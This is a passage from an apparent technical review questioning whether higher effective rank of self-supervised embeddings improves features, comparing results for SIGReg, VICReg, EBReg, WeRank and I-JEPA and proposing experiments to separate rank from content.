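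Suppose the embeddings follow a zero-mean Gaussian with variance $\delta^2$ along some direction, independently of the other directions. The score along that direction is $-\tilde h/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$, so on average each embedding moves away from zero in proportion to its distance from zero. A direction with little variance therefore gains more, but along a direction with none, the embeddings do not move on average. As with VICReg's terms, the variance that grows can include nuisance variation that both views share.

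Kappiyath and colleagues measured the effective rank of the representations and ImageNet probe accuracy for three encoders, each with its own training recipe.

| Encoder | Training | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SIGReg | 1,256 | 66.42% |
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 1,368 | 68.02% |
| ResNet-50 | EBReg | 1,431 | 67.92% |
| ViT-Large | SIGReg | 648 | 75.32% |
| ViT-Large | EBReg | 759 | 75.57% |
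| ViT-Huge | I-JEPA | 540 | 79.03% |
| ViT-Huge | I-JEPA with StoP | 527 | 79.33% |
| ViT-Huge | I-JEPA with StoP and EBReg | 957 | 79.41% |

The ViT-Huge runs are the most informative because they add EBReg to an existing loss instead of replacing part of it. Rank rose by 82%, but accuracy rose by only 0.08 points, or 40 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. StoP, which adds noise to the predictor's position information, raised accuracy by almost four times as much while rank fell slightly.

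This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument in RankMe, in which higher rank keeps helping until it nears the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so by that argument raising the rank from 527 to 957 should have helped noticeably. The extra directions might be more useful for other tasks, but these figures cover only ImageNet.

EBReg is also sensitive to its settings. On ResNet-50, raising $\gamma$ from 0.34 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 63.4%, and lowering it to 0.25 gave 64.3%. The comparison includes accuracy but not rank. If the larger $\gamma$ also raised rank, as one would expect, the 4.5-point drop would be the result of spreading the embeddings too hard.

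### Regularising one layer or all of them

Other methods act on the weights instead of the vectors. WeRank, an earlier method, adds the penalty

$$\lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^\top - \mathbf{I}\rVert^2$$

for the weight matrices throughout the network. At its minimum, the rows of $\mathbf{W}$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so a layer can't switch off any of its output directions. Manna and colleagues argued that this restricts the network too much and applied the penalty only to the last layer, whose output enters the contrastive loss. They compared the two approaches on SimCLR without a projector, using a nearest-neighbour classifier.

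| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 52.8% | 45.8% |
| Whole encoder | 84.9% | 52.6% | 44.7% |
| Last layer only | 85.1% | 53.1% | 46.8% |

On the CIFAR datasets, penalising the last layer raised the singular values of the representations, which suggests milder dimensional collapse. Accuracy improved by 0.3 to 1.0 points, but gains this small are hard to rely on without knowing how much accuracy varies between runs. Using a projector without any penalty helped more, giving 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 56.3% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-100 result suggests that a penalty against collapse can do harm if it acts on the whole encoder.

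Manna and colleagues also limited rank directly. They fixed some of the 512 coordinates of the representation at a constant value throughout training, so the rank of the covariance matrix couldn't exceed the number of free coordinates. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Free coordinates | Others fixed at 0 | Others fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49.4% | 41.1% |
| 400 | 52.2% | 44.3% |
| 480 | 52.5% | 45.9% |

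Accuracy was 52.8% with all 512 coordinates free, so capping the rank at 200 lowered it by 3.4 points when the other coordinates were 0. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 1.3 points. This is some of the better evidence that too few directions can hurt, though the loss is modest given that more than 60% of the coordinates were no longer free.

Fixing the same coordinates at 1 imposes the same cap on rank but lowers the score by a further 7 to 8 points. One likely reason is that fixing 312 coordinates at 1 adds 312 to the dot product of any two vectors, which pushes the cosine similarity used in the loss towards 1 whatever the images show. An intervention that seems to change only rank can therefore also change the training task.

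### Higher rank with lower accuracy

Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained a very small vision transformer on STL-10 and found several cases where rank and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Their loss combined agreement between views, prediction of hidden patches and an anti-collapse term. The table gives the covariance effective rank of the 256-dimensional embeddings and the probe accuracy of the representations, averaged over five seeds.

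| Agreement term | Anti-collapse term | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | RDMReg | 109.8 | 55.1% |
| Contrastive | VICReg's variance and covariance terms | 248.4 | 51.1% |
| Squared distance | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |

(RDMReg resembles SIGReg but aims for a distribution without negative values.)

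Adding SIGReg to the contrastive runs nearly halved the rank and raised accuracy by 3.4 points. VICReg's terms brought rank close to its maximum of 256, but accuracy was 3.9 points lower than with SIGReg. Giakoumoglou and colleagues think the covariance penalty conflicts with the prediction loss, because the loss creates correlations between features and the penalty pushes those correlations toward zero. Adding a slowly averaged teacher to the SIGReg runs lowered rank slightly, from 87.5 to 83.2, and raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

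These are the ranks of the embeddings, and the rank of the representations could have changed differently. The table is therefore limited evidence about how rank relates to the quality of representations, but it is still evidence against choosing a training method by its embedding rank.

In the last row, SIGReg failed to produce a high rank. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute this to the squared-distance term, which had a weight of 1 compared with 0.05 for SIGReg and pulled the embeddings together faster than SIGReg could spread them out. But something else about the setup must also have kept rank low, because rank was only 7.3 when they trained with SIGReg alone, with no agreement or prediction term to oppose it.

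They also report that increasing SIGReg's weight in the squared-distance runs raised rank towards the contrastive values but lowered accuracy. This is a cleaner test than comparing different methods, because only one weight changed. RankMe had reported a similar result on Stanford Cars when VICReg's covariance weight was increased.

*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) gives a milder example from medical imaging. Of the four pretrained encoders it compared, VCR-JEPA, a version of JEPA with variance and covariance terms, had the highest effective rank through most layers. But encoders with higher rank did not always detect disease better.

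### Removing directions after training

Li and colleagues lowered rank in finished language models by deleting directions from the vectors. When they kept only the ten strongest directions, accuracy on SciQ's four-option science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5% in Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% in OLMo-2 7B. Guessing would give 25%. Removing the strongest directions instead had minimal effect.

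The weaker directions evidently contain much of the information these models need to answer the questions. That supports measuring the whole spectrum, but it doesn't show that a higher effective rank is better. The strongest directions account for much of the variance, and removing them can raise effective rank. For example, covariance eigenvalues of 16, 4, 1 and 1 give a covariance effective rank of 2.28. Removing the largest raises it to 2.38, even though one fewer direction remains.

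Deleting directions also overstates how much a model depends on them, because the rest of the model was trained with all of them present. After the deletion, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy was 15.5%, which is far enough below chance to suggest that its errors were systematic rather than random. Refitting the output layer to the remaining ten directions would show how much information they hold. Keeping ten random directions instead would be a useful control, to test whether the strongest ten do any better.

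### Why these experiments don't isolate rank

An intervention can show that rank itself improves features only if it affects accuracy solely by changing rank. None of the training experiments above meets that condition. ResidualPred changes how quickly the encoder learns and which directions avoid collapse. SIGReg and EBReg also change the shape of the embedding distribution, and their gradients in the encoder compete with those of the main loss. An orthogonal last layer changes the gradients that reach every earlier layer.

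Any of these side effects, rather than the change in rank, could improve or damage the features. The experiments also can't rule out that rank matters. An intervention could improve the features by raising rank but damage them in some unrelated way, leaving accuracy unchanged, as it was in the ViT-Huge runs.

### Experiments that would separate rank from content

The simplest test needs no retraining. Take a trained model's representations, write them as $\mathbf{Z}=\mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$, and flatten the spectrum by degrees:

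$$\mathbf{Z}_t = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{1-t}\mathbf{V}^\top, \qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, RankMe rises from 3.36 at $t=0$ to 3.83 at $t=0.5$ and 4 at $t=1$. The transformation is reversible, so it preserves the information. If a regularised probe does better at higher $t$, the more even spectrum must be the reason. This experiment would measure how much rank helps a probe read existing features, but not whether it helps a network learn them.

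One can also hold rank fixed and vary the content. In a small experiment that could serve as a model, *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) appended four coordinates identifying an image's visual domain to a 512-dimensional representation and left the class predictor unchanged. Effective rank rose slightly, from 73.6 to 74.0, and the predictions did not change. A stronger version would append either useful coordinates or random ones, with equal variances and no correlation with the existing coordinates. Both representations would have the same covariance effective rank, so any difference in probe accuracy would have to come from the content.

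Testing the effect on learning requires new training runs. Effective rank is differentiable wherever the singular values are nonzero and distinct, so researchers could add a penalty that steers it towards a chosen curve $r^\star$ over the course of training:

$$\lambda\,\big(\log\operatorname{erank}(\mathbf{Z}) - \log r^\star\big)^2$$

For I-JEPA, one group of runs could hold rank at its peak while another follows the decline seen in ordinary runs. Both groups would have the same penalty, so its side effects would differ less between them than if only one group had it. The side effects wouldn't be identical, because holding rank up may require larger gradients than letting it fall.

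The network could still meet the target by inflating nuisance variation. To check for this, researchers could hold rank at the same level by a second method, such as adjusting the weight on EBReg. If both methods gave the same accuracy at the same rank, and accuracy changed when the target changed, that would be good evidence that rank itself matters. If accuracy differed between methods at equal rank, the content of the directions would be the better explanation. The simulated images in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* would be a good place to start, because their three factors are known and a probe could test whether the penalty preserved them.
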